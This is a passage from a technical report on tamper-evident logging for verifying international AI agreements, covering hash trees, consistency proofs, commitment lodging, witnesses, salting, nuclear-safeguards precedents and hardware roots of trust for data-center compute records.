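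Suppose the operator lodged a root when the log had only six records. The left branch, with R1 to R4, already had the hash 25, and the pair R5 and R6 had the hash 70. Together these give 37 × 25 + 11 × 70 = 1,695, so the inspector received 95. After two more records the operator lodges 18, as in the diagram. To connect the two roots, it sends the inspector 25, 70 and 43.

1. 25 and 70 give 95, the old root.
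2. 70 and 43 give 63.
3. 25 and 63 give 18, the new root.

Both calculations use the same 25 and 70. Since 25 fixes R1 to R4 and 70 fixes R5 and R6, the new log must begin with the same six records as the old one. The inspector learns this without seeing any records. If the operator had changed R3 between the two lodgings, the left branch would no longer hash to 25, and with a secure hash function the operator could not find numbers that produced both roots.

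The history tree is also convenient for the operator. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the operator can keep it in write-once storage. To add records, the operator needs only the hashes of the largest full branches, at most 34 in the running example. That example produces 1,667 records per second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core while signing a new commitment for every event. It reached 10,500 events per second when signing was moved elsewhere, and an operator that lodges hourly has to sign only once an hour.

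The sizes below assume 32-byte hashes and leave out the opened record itself.

| | A new structure each hour | One structure for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | 6 million | 12.96 billion |
| Proof of one record in a tree | At most 23 hashes, 736 bytes | At most 34 hashes, 1,088 bytes |
| Proof of one record in a chain, on average | 96 megabytes | 207 gigabytes |
| Proof that the log has only grown | Not applicable | At most 35 hashes, 1,120 bytes |
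| Roots lodged in 90 days | 2,160, about 69 kilobytes | 2,160, about 69 kilobytes |

The 34 is the number of halvings needed to get from 12.96 billion records to one, since 12.96 billion lies between 2<sup>33</sup> (about 8.6 billion) and 2<sup>34</sup> (about 17.2 billion). Proofs for 3,200 random records would total at most 3.5 megabytes. Consistency proofs linking all 2,160 roots would add 2.4 megabytes.

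Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. They build a tree for each batch of records and then chain the roots:

*R*<sub>t</sub> = H(*M*<sub>t</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>t−1</sub>)

The root of batch *t* is *M*<sub>t</sub>, and the system publishes only *R*<sub>t</sub>. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next link no longer matches. In tests on artificial logs, the full system caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the software works, since the hash function already guarantees that such changes will show.

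In the running example, this design would need at most 23 hashes to reach an hour's root and then up to 69 kilobytes of other roots to reach the latest link. A single growing tree needs only 1,088 bytes, but an inspector could easily handle either amount. The growing tree is more useful when several inspectors receive roots at different times, or when a new inspector joins late, because any two roots can be linked directly. An operator can still give different inspectors different roots, and the inspectors can discover this only by comparing the roots they hold.

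### Certificate Transparency

The most familiar use of these trees is in web security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an attacker controls, may issue a certificate for a site to someone who doesn't own it. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The log returns a signed timestamp for each submission. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, and a log that cannot produce one has evidently malfunctioned.

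Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it handles incomplete branches. Their specification, RFC 9162, replaced the earlier RFC 6962, but software for the older version is still in use. In the mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), a participant pointed to code that checks consistency proofs for both RFC 6962 logs and a newer kind of log, static-ct-api. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore reuse tested software for this part of the work.

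An inspection scheme for compute logs could not copy all of Certificate Transparency, because that system relies on its logs being public. Anyone can download and search a certificate log, and a site owner immediately recognizes a certificate that should not exist. A data-center inspector has only the root hashes and has to ask the operator for everything else.

Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, that history trees give short proofs that entries have only been added to a log, but that looking up a particular certificate requires a proof as long as the log. An inspector who asks for every training job in a given hour faces the same difficulty. The operator can prove that each record it shows is in the log, but not that it has shown every matching record.

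Crosby and Wallach solve this by labeling both the records and the hashes above them. Suppose that R3 and R6 are training records and the other six are not. The operator marks those two and every hash above them, and includes the marks in what it hashes. When the inspector asks for all training records, the operator opens R3 and R6 and supplies the hashes for R4, R5, the pair R1 and R2, and the pair R7 and R8. Those hashes are unmarked, so the inspector can see that no marked branch is missing. Each hash could instead carry the number of training minutes beneath it, and the root would then give the inspector a declared total for the hour.

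Crosby and Wallach assumed that honest clients label events when they submit them. In a data center the operator attaches the labels, so a list of training records is complete only if the operator labeled all of its training as training. Labels still save the inspector effort, because the inspector can concentrate on opening records that the operator declared harmless.

The same method lets the operator delete old records by agreement. The parties might let the operator delete records of idle accelerators after 90 days but require it to keep training records for five years. The operator replaces each branch of idle records with its unmarked hash, and the inspector can verify that no branch with a training record has been removed. The remaining records and these hashes still produce the original root.

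### Locating a change

A wrong root shows that something in the hour has changed, but not which of the six million records. This could matter to an honest operator whose disk has damaged a few of them. In Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme, a trusted notary, who could be the inspector, stores extra check data with each hourly root. This takes about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries the device writes. The notary can locate a change to within less than a second by comparing the stored check data with data calculated from the current log.

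If the whole data center were treated as one device, 90 days of check data would take up about 17 megabytes. If each accelerator were treated as a device, the check data would also show which accelerator's records had changed, but it would take up 1.7 terabytes. A simpler option for the running example is to lodge 60 roots each hour, one for every minute. These would take up about 4 megabytes over 90 days and would narrow a mismatch to 100,000 records.

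### Keys that change with every record

Up to an hour passes after a record is written before a hash that covers it is lodged. During that time, anyone who takes control of the logging machine could rewrite the recent records and recalculate the hashes. Signing each record does not help if the signing key is still on the machine, because the intruder can use it to sign the rewritten records.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. Their scheme uses message authentication codes, or MACs, which are short tags that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Applied to a data center, it would work as follows:

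1. Before logging starts, the logging device and the inspector agree on a secret key, *A*<sub>0</sub>.
2. For each record, the device extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate a tag for the newest hash.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next key and erases the old one.

*tag*<sub>j</sub> = MAC(*A*<sub>j</sub>, *h*<sub>j</sub>), *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>j</sub>)

The inspector still has *A*<sub>0</sub> and can use it to calculate every later key and check every tag. An intruder who opens the device just after record 1,000 finds only *A*<sub>1001</sub>. To forge a tag for record 1,000, the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. Bellare and Yee (2001), in work first released in 1998, developed forward-secure authentication as a general method and applied it to access logs on computers that intruders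 might break into.

Forward security assumes that the machine is honest at first and falls under hostile control later. Crosby and Wallach instead assumed that whoever runs the log is untrustworthy from the beginning, which is closer to the position of an inspector facing a rival state. An operator that knows *A*<sub>0</sub> can calculate every key and produce a valid tag for any record. The scheme therefore helps only if the logging device's hardware keeps the keys from the operator. In that case, an operator that forces the device open at 14:40 can falsify records made from then on, but not those made between 14:00 and 14:40.

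The shared key also lets the inspector frame the operator, because anyone who holds *A*<sub>0</sub> can produce a valid tag for an invented record. Hicks lists protection against this, known as non-frameability, among the properties that researchers have proved for Certificate Transparency. An AI agreement could provide this protection by using forward-secure digital signatures instead of MACs, since an inspector can check a signature without being able to create one. Alternatively, both sides could sign each root when the operator lodges it.

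Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines send their latest hashes to one another and record the hashes they receive in their own logs. An intruder who rewrites one machine's log must then also rewrite the logs that hold its hashes. Exchanging hashes every minute between the racks of a single data center would take few resources, but it would do little against an operator that controls all the racks. Exchanges would be more useful between data centers run by rival operators.

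### Records that disappear before lodging

Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that cryptography cannot prevent the deletion of log entries. It can only make deletion detectable, and deletion of the newest entries is the hardest to detect. A chain of 1,000 records with the last 40 missing is still a valid chain of 960 records. If the operator has not yet lodged a hash that covers the last 40, the inspector has no hash that would show they are missing.

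Changing the keys does not entirely solve the problem. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder could exploit KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored every tag in readable form next to its entry. The intruder deletes the recent entries and puts back the tag from the last entry it wants to keep. That tag is genuine, so the shortened log passes the check.

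The logging system Nitro keeps one running tag in memory that covers the whole log, and overwrites it with each new entry. From time to time Nitro also saves a copy of the tag so that an auditor can later locate any tampering, but it encrypts the copy with a value it then discards. An intruder who wanted the log to end at entry 960 would need the tag as it stood just after that entry, and cannot recover it.

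The minute-by-minute log has a simpler defense because its length is fixed. A log with one entry per job has no expected length, so Nitro's method would help more there. An operator that controls the logging software can evade all these defenses by replacing the last hour's records with false ones before calculating the root.

Records can also go missing without any dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues put several existing logging systems under heavy load and found that they lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none. These systems record every request a program makes to the operating system, which on a busy server happens far more often than once a minute, so the finding matters more for detailed logs than for the running example. An entry that the software drops before hashing leaves no trace in the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly state that their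 recorder protects the entries it receives but does not aim to ensure that it receives them all.

### When a hash function fails

Like MD4, SHA-1 was recommended and later broken. When it was a US government standard, Schneier and Kelsey gave it as an example of a suitable function, as did Maniatis and Baker. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding them took about nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than a brute-force search would have needed.

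The researchers created both files themselves. Finding a file that matches a hash somebody else has already fixed is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it for SHA-1. A root that an honest operator lodged under SHA-1 in 2005 would still be good evidence that its records have not changed. The danger is that an operator prepared two versions of a record with the same hash before lodging it. Inspectors cannot be sure when that first became possible, because a state might discover an attack years before academic researchers publish one.

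Renewal should therefore happen while the old function still looks sound. The inspector could hash only the 2,160 old roots with the new function in a fraction of a second, but this would repeat the mistake in Haber and Stornetta's original renewal method. The new hash would protect the roots, but the connection between each root and its records would still depend on the old function.

The operator has to build a new tree from the records themselves, using the new hash function, and lodge the new root. To open a record after that, it proves that the record lies under both the old and new roots. The old root shows when the record first existed, and the new root shows that the operator had settled on this version before anyone could forge a match under the old function. The inspector does not need to see any records at renewal, because an operator that built the new tree from different records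 could not pass both checks later. Two proofs of 34 hashes each take 2,176 bytes together.

Renewal takes little computation for a small log. The running example's records and random numbers come to about 3 terabytes for 90 days. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes per second could read them and build the new tree in a little over two hours. A full year of inputs and outputs, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at 1,260 petabytes, would take one core about 80 years, or 1,000 cores about a month. Renewal also requires the original records, so the operator can't renew the commitment for anything it has deleted.

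The parties could also build two trees over the same records from the start, using hash functions of different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, and lodge both roots in case one function is later broken. To substitute a false record, the operator would need one that matched under both functions. The inspector would have to store 138 kilobytes every 90 days instead of 69. Laurie and colleagues make the hash function a setting of each log, chosen from a public register of approved functions. This makes it easier to adopt a new function for future logs but does not renew the old ones.

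## Lodging the commitments

A root protects the records it covers only after the operator has handed it over. Inspectors need to receive roots often enough that the operator has little time to rewrite records beforehand, and in a form that neither side can later dispute.

### How often to lodge

The operator can rewrite a record undetected for at most one lodging interval, which is a month if lodging is monthly and an hour if it is hourly. The table shows the running example with four different intervals.

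| Interval | Records open to rewriting just before a delivery | Roots in 90 days | Size of the roots | Fees on Ethereum | Fees on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.32 billion | 3 | 96 bytes | $21 | Under 1 cent |
| 1 day | 144 million | 90 | 2.9 kilobytes | $620 | 21 cents |
| 1 hour | 6 million | 2,160 | 69 kilobytes | $14,900 | $5 |
| 1 minute | 100,000 | 129,600 | 4.1 megabytes | $892,000 | $297 |

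The fees apply only if the operator posts its roots on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. They are based on measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, who projected that posting a root would cost $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of Ethereum. Sending roots straight to an inspector costs almost nothing, even at one a minute, so cost is rarely the deciding factor.

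The interval between deliveries should depend on how quickly the operator might discover that it needs a different record. Suppose the agreement allows inspections at 24 hours' notice. An operator that lodges commitments monthly, and receives notice four weeks after its last delivery, has a day to rewrite four weeks of records. If it lodged them hourly, it could rewrite less than an hour of records. The interval should therefore be much shorter than the notice period, and the agreement could also require an extra delivery as soon as notice arrives.

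How long it takes to falsify a record also depends on the kind of record. An operator can change a label from "training" to "idle" in a moment. Faking inputs and outputs that will pass re-execution takes longer, because the operator has to run a substitute computation to produce them and must also have records for the accelerators that run it.

When network taps compute the hashes, the hashes leave the building almost immediately. The interval then matters mainly for records the operator writes itself, such as the manifest. However short the interval is, an operator can lodge false records that it prepared in advance.

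### A single delivery

Consider the delivery at 15:00 on day 31, the 735th since the last visit. The operator sends a message that contains:

- the name of the data center and the sequence number, 735
- the number of records so far, 4.41 billion
- the root of the tree over all those records
- a hash of the previous signed delivery, number 734
- a random number that the inspector issued at 14:00
- the operator's signature on all of the above

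It attaches a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. The whole package takes up about 1.3 kilobytes.

The hash of the previous delivery and the inspector's random number both come from *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), which describes a scheme for nuclear declarations. The hash links each signed delivery to the one before it. The random number shows that the operator made the commitment after the inspector issued the number. Together with the arrival time, it shows that the operator calculated root 735 between 14:00 and 15:00, although the records under the root could still be older or false.

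The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The inspector checks the signature, confirms that 735 follows 734 and that the log has grown by exactly six million records, and checks the consistency proof.
2. The inspector signs a receipt that gives the sequence number, the root and the arrival time, along with a new random number for the 16:00 delivery.
3. The operator checks the receipt and stores it with its records.

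The operator signs the root so that it cannot disown the root later. Without the signature, an operator whose records failed to match on day 90 could claim that the inspector had invented the root. The receipt protects the operator from a dishonest inspector. Without it, the inspector might discard root 735 and report that nothing arrived, or claim that it came six hours late. The signed timestamps in Certificate Transparency offer similar protection.

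Because the operator has to deliver first, an inspector can still accept a delivery and refuse to send the receipt. Signatures alone cannot prevent this, so the operator should report a missing receipt within minutes and send the same delivery to a second recipient.

The operator and the inspector should each record when the hashes arrive, as they do in Cankaya's design. The tap in that design sends no timestamps of its own, because the last digits of a very precise time could hide a message.

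The agreement also needs a deadline, say ten minutes past the hour, after which the inspector reports a missing delivery to the operator and the other parties. Otherwise the operator could choose its own lodging interval by claiming a fault whenever it wanted more time. Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay among the limitations of their system, and note that only someone who watches for regular deliveries would notice it. A power cut can also delay a delivery, so the inspector is not accusing the operator of cheating by reporting one. But whatever the cause of the delay, if root 735 arrives at 21:00, the operator has had more than six hours to rewrite the records. The inspector can respond by opening more records from that period.

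### Exposing dropped commitments

Sometimes the inspector owns the device that produces the hashes, but the cable that carries them runs through the operator's building. The operator could then remove a hash before it leaves the building. If a tap produces hashes A, B, C and D and the operator deletes C, the inspector receives A, B and D and has no reason to suspect that a fourth existed.

Sequence numbers would show that C is missing, but the operator could blame a faulty cable and later supply a different C. To prevent this, the tap signs a root calculated over all the hashes so far, which after D means all four. The inspector, who has only A, B and D, calculates a different root, and only the original C will make the two roots match.

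Cankaya suggests, as an open question, that taps could sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, which are rows of complete hash trees that grow as new entries arrive. To hide a deletion, the operator would have to block the root that would reveal it and every later one, and the inspector would notice that the roots had stopped arriving.

The method works only if the operator does not control the signing key. An operator that signs its own totals can omit C from both the deliveries and the totals. Cankaya's taps can also detect whether the operator's equipment forwarded each hash correctly, but he has not settled how a tap could raise an alarm through a channel that the operator cannot block.

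### Where to lodge

| Recipient | What the parties must trust | When a missing delivery comes to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | The agency's honesty and security | Within the hour | A single point of failure |
| Each treaty party | At least one honest recipient | Within the hour | The operator can send them different roots |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | When someone asks for the timestamp | The operator can stamp two versions and hide one |
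| Public log or blockchain | The log's operator or the network | Within the hour, if someone watches | Outages, and publicity |
| Sealed device on site | The seal and the hardware | At the visit | A successful break-in exposes all 90 days |

Lodging the commitments with a single agency is the simplest choice, but rival governments may suspect the agency of favoring the other side. If an attacker destroys the agency's copies, nobody else can show what the operator lodged.

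Sending every root to every treaty party removes that dependence and takes little bandwidth, because 20 parties would each receive about 3 megabytes in 90 days. It also suits reciprocal agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require states to demonstrate their own compliance while checking that of others. Rival states would then hold one another's roots.

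Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the operator sends a hash to a trusted timestamping service and gets back a signed token containing the hash and the time. The service never sees the records, but it also has no duty to tell an inspector about the token. An operator could therefore have two versions of the same hour stamped, one true and one false, and wait until day 90 to decide which token to show. A token is useful as independent evidence of the time, but the operator must still deliver the root to the inspector.

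Bindschaedler and colleagues close this loophole by using a blockchain on which the first root a registered operator posts for a period counts, and a conflicting later root is evidence of misconduct. They argue that a public blockchain is worth its cost when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They think a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have chosen an auditor in advance, though they did not test the alternatives against one another. An arms-control agreement names its inspectors in advance, so by this reasoning it would need a blockchain only as a backup.

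Public blockchains are also poorly suited to a strict timetable. Hicks notes that entries may appear out of order, because the miners who add them favor the transactions that pay the most. If the network fails, no roots can be posted until it recovers. The treaty parties could instead run a private blockchain and add entries as they arrive. Hicks considers this much closer to a system like Certificate Transparency.

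A sealed device inside the data center collects the roots and keeps them until the inspector's visit. A state that refuses any permanent outgoing link might accept this. However, the roots stay within the operator's reach for 90 days. If the operator can open the device and replace its contents without leaving traces, hourly lodging gives no more protection than lodging every 90 days. As a compromise, the device could collect a root each hour while the operator sends the latest one to the inspector once a day. Breaking the seal would then let the operator rewrite at most one day's records.

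When states do not trust a common agency, having the operator send each commitment to every party looks like the strongest option. One honest recipient is enough to prove what the operator lodged with it, although the others may have received a different commitment.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator creates a split view when it shows different versions of one log to different inspectors. Suppose country A's intelligence service already knows about a training run on day 31, and country B will inspect next. The operator sends country A the roots of a log that includes the run, and sends country B the roots of a log in which the accelerators were idle. Each series of roots is consistent with itself, so each country's checks succeed.

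Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this by splitting a log of 10,000 events at ten different points. Checking a single version caught none of the splits, while comparing it with the roots posted on a blockchain caught all ten. A and B could do the same by comparing the roots they hold. If they find two different roots numbered 735, the operator's signature on both proves that it lied, and neither country could have forged the evidence.

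Computer scientists call this exchange of roots gossip. It fails if the recipients do not talk to each other, or if one keeps quiet to protect the operator. To guard against this, the agreement can appoint *witnesses*, independent parties that co-sign roots. A witness signs a new root only if a consistency proof shows that it extends the last root the witness signed. Inspectors reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnesses see only hashes, never the records.

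Suppose there are *n* witnesses and each root needs *k* signatures. For the operator to get two conflicting roots accepted, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. If only three signatures were required, it would need one. Requiring more signatures also makes outages more disruptive, since the operator couldn't get four signatures if two of the five witnesses were absent.

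Witnesses should have little reason to cooperate with one another, so rival states are good candidates. A witness that signs two conflicting roots leaves proof of its dishonesty. Hicks explains that a blockchain replaces gossip with a procedure by which its computers agree on one version.

### Guessing what lies behind a hash

An inspector can guess short or predictable records from their hashes, and Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much text makes this impractical. If a tap hashes each token of a model's reply separately, in a predictable wrapper, the inspector can read every reply with a table of 200,000 hashes, one for each token in the vocabulary.

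Longer pieces of text take more guesses. A specialized chip for mining Bitcoin can calculate about 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a month. A sequence of *n* random tokens has (2 × 10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so the longest sequence the chip is sure to guess within a month is

*n* = log(5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>) / log(2 × 10<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 3.9 tokens

Real text is more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the limit rises to

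*n* = log(5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>) / log(1,000) ≈ 7 tokens

Even with a thousand chips, the attacker raises the first limit only to 4.5 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues also expect a chip designed for these longer inputs to run 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin miner. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

The assumption of 1,000 plausible tokens may be too favorable to the operator. An inspector could use a language model to try the most likely continuations first. If ten candidates per token were enough, the chip could find a message of about 20 tokens in a month and a ten-token message in less than a millisecond. A group of 100 packets would still be safe from this kind of search. But length doesn't protect a text that the inspector can guess as a whole, such as a standard refusal or a page from a known document.

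Hashing each record with a secret random number, called a *salt*, protects even those texts. Cankaya and colleagues point out that today's replies already contain details an inspector may not know, such as the exact time of the response. These work as accidental salts, but operators might remove them to save storage. With larger groups, the tap needs no secret input from the operator, which is a practical advantage.

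Records of accelerator activity need salts even more. Suppose a record has 1,000 possible job labels, 700 power readings, 80 levels of memory use and 60 temperatures. The inspector already knows the chip number and the minute, which leaves about 3.4 billion possibilities. A chip running at the Bitcoin rate would try them all in 17 microseconds. Without salts, every record the operator opened would therefore also reveal its neighbor in the tree.

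Each record needs its own salt. If the operator used one salt for a whole hour, opening a single record would reveal that salt and leave the other records open to guessing. The operator can calculate each salt from a master key and the record's number instead of storing 12.96 billion of them, much as Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate encryption key for each event. In the running example, this would avoid storing 0.4 terabytes of random numbers, but anyone who obtained the master key could calculate every salt.

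### What the deliveries reveal

Even if the records are perfectly hidden, the number and timing of deliveries can leak information. If a tap sent one hash for every 150 packets, the 100,000-GPU data center that Cankaya and colleagues describe would produce about 1.3 million hashes per second at full speed. If the rate fell to 400,000 at night, the inspector would learn that traffic had dropped to about 30% of capacity. Over several months, the inspector could also learn how demand was growing and when the company launched new products.

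Lodging commitments on a fixed timetable hides most of what they would reveal about how busy the data center is. One root an hour looks the same whether the accelerators are busy or idle, and the record count lodged with it is always six million. A log with one entry per job reveals more, because its record count shows how many jobs ran. The operator could pad such a log with empty records to an agreed total and, if challenged, open them to show that they are empty.

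A tap built by the inspector's country could also send secrets out of the building by delaying some hashes by a few microseconds. Cankaya has the operator's equipment receive the hashes and release them in batches or at random times, which destroys any message encoded in the timing. A device could also signal by failing on purpose, and each failure would convey one bit. He therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

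### Remote monitoring at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already collects evidence from sites between inspections. It reports having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide, which monitor long operations such as the weeks it can take to refuel a reactor. The data either go to the agency in real time over a secure connection or stay on site until inspectors review them. A data center could handle its roots in either way.

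Instruments also record temperature, flow, and neutron and gamma radiation. IAEA Bulletin (2016) describes them as transmitting encrypted data around the clock. Inspectors then judge whether the data fit the facility's reported operations.

This kind of monitoring depends on authentication, which lets the agency confirm that data came from its own instrument and that nobody changed them in transit. *Ahaus Field Test Remote Data Transmission Phase II* (1998) called the lossless acquisition of authentic data at IAEA headquarters the most important requirement, and also required encryption for confidentiality. Authentication does not detect false input. A camera will sign an image of a photograph that somebody has placed in front of its lens, and a compute-logging device will sign a false record in the same way.

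Some older equipment, including analog cameras the agency has used in areas of high radiation, cannot digitally authenticate its signals. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014) reports that in 2013 the agency began testing a chip that detects changes in the wiring instead.

The agency also looks for gaps in recorded images. Conference abstracts published by the IAEA mention image-review software that searches for missing scenes and black images, though they describe its capabilities as less than optimal. A treaty can explicitly authorize remote transmission. For example, Article 6 of India's additional protocol, which supplements its inspection agreement with the agency, provides for "attended and unattended transmission of information" from the agency's instruments.

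Remote transmission of nuclear safeguards data has grown rapidly because it reduces the effort and cost of inspection, according to Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*. But some states still hesitate to allow it, and remote sites need reliable power and communications. The nuclear precedent shows that states will sometimes accept a permanent outgoing link from a sensitive facility. It protects secrecy less than hash commitments would, because the IAEA can read the data it receives, while a data-center inspector would receive only hashes.

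### The escrow for nuclear declarations

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed their escrow for an inspected state that wants to keep its data secret at first. In talks on North Korea's nuclear program, the United States wanted a complete list of sites and weapons at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target map if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would prepare the full declaration, hand over a single hash of it, and reveal the contents site by site as the negotiations advanced.

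The declaration is a Merkle tree with a place for each point on a grid covering the country. The grid lines are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points. Each place in the tree holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that no site exists at that point. The root therefore does not reveal how many sites the state has declared, a number that Philippe and colleagues expected to be about 100 to 200.

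Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with one random number from the state and one from the inspectors. It also contains the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. The state can open the outer layer first and keep the inventory hidden until just before an inspection. A compute log could use the same structure, with the job type in the outer layer and the code and data in the inner one.

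The fixed grid also lets inspectors ask about places the state has not mentioned. If the United States suspected activity at a location, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry declared a site there, the site would await a later inspection. Otherwise, the suspicion would call for a special inspection. The risk of exposure gives the state a reason to declare everything at the start.

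*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) first applied the idea to states reluctant to declare their warheads. King's College London later suggested that a blockchain could hold such an escrow. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a state show that its records satisfy a treaty limit without revealing them.

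The escrow is a closer model for compute logs than the IAEA's cameras, because the inspecting side holds a commitment to data it cannot read. But Philippe and colleagues could rely on inspectors to compare each entry with buildings and weapons that still exist. An inspector who opens a compute record from day 31 cannot compare it with the computation itself, which ended long before.

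## Trusting the device that writes the log

A hash protects a false record as well as a true one, so the inspector needs a separate reason to believe that each record was true when it was written. One approach is to have a special device write the log. The device would run only agreed software and sign its records with a key that the operator cannot access.

The inspector then has to trust the device. One component can check another, but the checking has to start with a component that nothing else in the system checks. Engineers call this component the *hardware root of trust*, and everyone has to assume that it works correctly.

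### The parts of a root of trust

A device that keeps a trustworthy log needs five features, and each one blocks a different way of cheating.

| Feature | What it adds to the log | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Ties each record to one chip | Write records on an ordinary computer |
| Measured boot | Shows which software wrote the record | Run a logging program that lies |
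| Counter that only goes up | Numbers the records | Throw a record away and write another |
| Protected clock | Dates the records | Turn back the clock and log the hour again |
| Tamper response | Erases the key if someone opens the device | Extract the key and sign anything |

The manufacturer usually installs the device key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine product. The certificate lets an inspector check the chip's signatures. An operator who extracts the key can sign anything with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and it is just as serious for chips that report their own work.

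In a *measured boot*, the device hashes each program before starting it and stores the hash, so it can later report exactly which software it loaded. In a *secure boot*, the device refuses to run any system software without an approved signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes secure boot as the only feature essential to on-chip logging. The manufacturer normally approves the software, but the parties might be able to give that power to the inspector by revoking the manufacturer's keys.

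The counter gives each record a number that nobody can use again. The same report suggests a second counter, which would go up by one for every clock cycle a chip ran without properly signed firmware. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, an operator that switched to its own firmware for an hour would add 5.4 trillion to the count. A 64-bit counter would take about 390 years at that speed to return to zero.

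A chip without an outside source of time can only count its own cycles, so an operator who changed the clock speed could make the chip's recorded minutes longer or shorter than real ones. The inspector's hourly random number limits this error if the device copies it into each record, because the record cannot have been made before the number was issued.

Tamper response requires sensors that detect when someone opens the device. Packaging that shows damage is simpler, but it works only if inspectors come and look at it.

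### Measuring software with a hash chain

The most familiar root of trust is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or circuit found in most laptops and servers. A TPM keeps measurements in registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only *extend* a register:

*new* = H(*old* ‖ *measurement*)

This is the hash chain formula with measurements in place of records, so the register's latest value fixes both every measurement since the computer started and their order.

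Suppose a server loads three programs when it starts. The table uses the toy function again.

| Program | Its hash | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 21 | 37 × 0 + 11 × 21 = 231 | 31 |
| Operating system | 64 | 37 × 31 + 11 × 64 = 1,851 | 51 |
| Logging program | 50 | 37 × 51 + 11 × 50 = 2,437 | 37 |

If the operator substitutes a dishonest logging program whose hash is 53, the register ends at 70 instead of 37. The program cannot prevent this, because the operating system extends the register before the program starts. Once running, the program can extend the register further, but with a real hash function it could not find a measurement that returns the register to 37.

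To check the server, the inspector sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register's value to produce an *attestation*. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation. The inspector then compares the register's value with the reference value for the agreed software.

The reference value normally comes from the manufacturer. If the inspector distrusts the manufacturer, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides emulate a correct startup in a secure environment and record the values it produces. No earlier program measures the first program to run, so a malicious version could report the hash of the honest one. Inspectors may therefore have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds this program.

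A TPM could also keep a history of jobs by extending a register with the hash of each program before it runs, as an existing Linux feature does. But a training script that reads its settings from a separate file has the same hash whatever the file contains. The register also resets whenever the server restarts, so the operator would have to account for every restart.

### One record from chip to log

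The following steps illustrate how these parts could work together for one record in the running example. They do not describe an existing product.

1. When accelerator 4,711 last started, it measured its own firmware, including the logging program.
2. At 14:31 on day 31, the firmware reads the chip's internal meters. The arithmetic units were busy for 93% of the minute, and the chip drew 640 watts. The firmware also receives a job label, "training", from the server's software.
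3. The firmware adds the chip number, the time, its own measurement and the inspector's 14:00 random number. It raises the counter to 44,072, because the chip has written one record a minute since the last visit.
4. It hashes the record with a salt and signs the hash with the device key.
5. The server stores the record, the salt and the signature. The hash goes into place 3,104,711 of the hour's tree, and the operator lodges the root at 15:00.

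An inspector who opens record 44,072 checks its inclusion proof and signature, compares the firmware measurement with the reference value, and confirms that the records on either side are numbered 44,071 and 44,073.

Signing every record would add about 0.8 terabytes over 90 days, at 64 bytes per signature. If each chip kept its own hash chain and signed only the last hash of each hour, the signatures would take up 14 gigabytes.

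The signature covers the whole record, but the power reading deserves more trust than the label, because the reading came from the chip and the label came from software that the operator controls. The firmware copied the label without checking it, so a false label would also get a valid signature.

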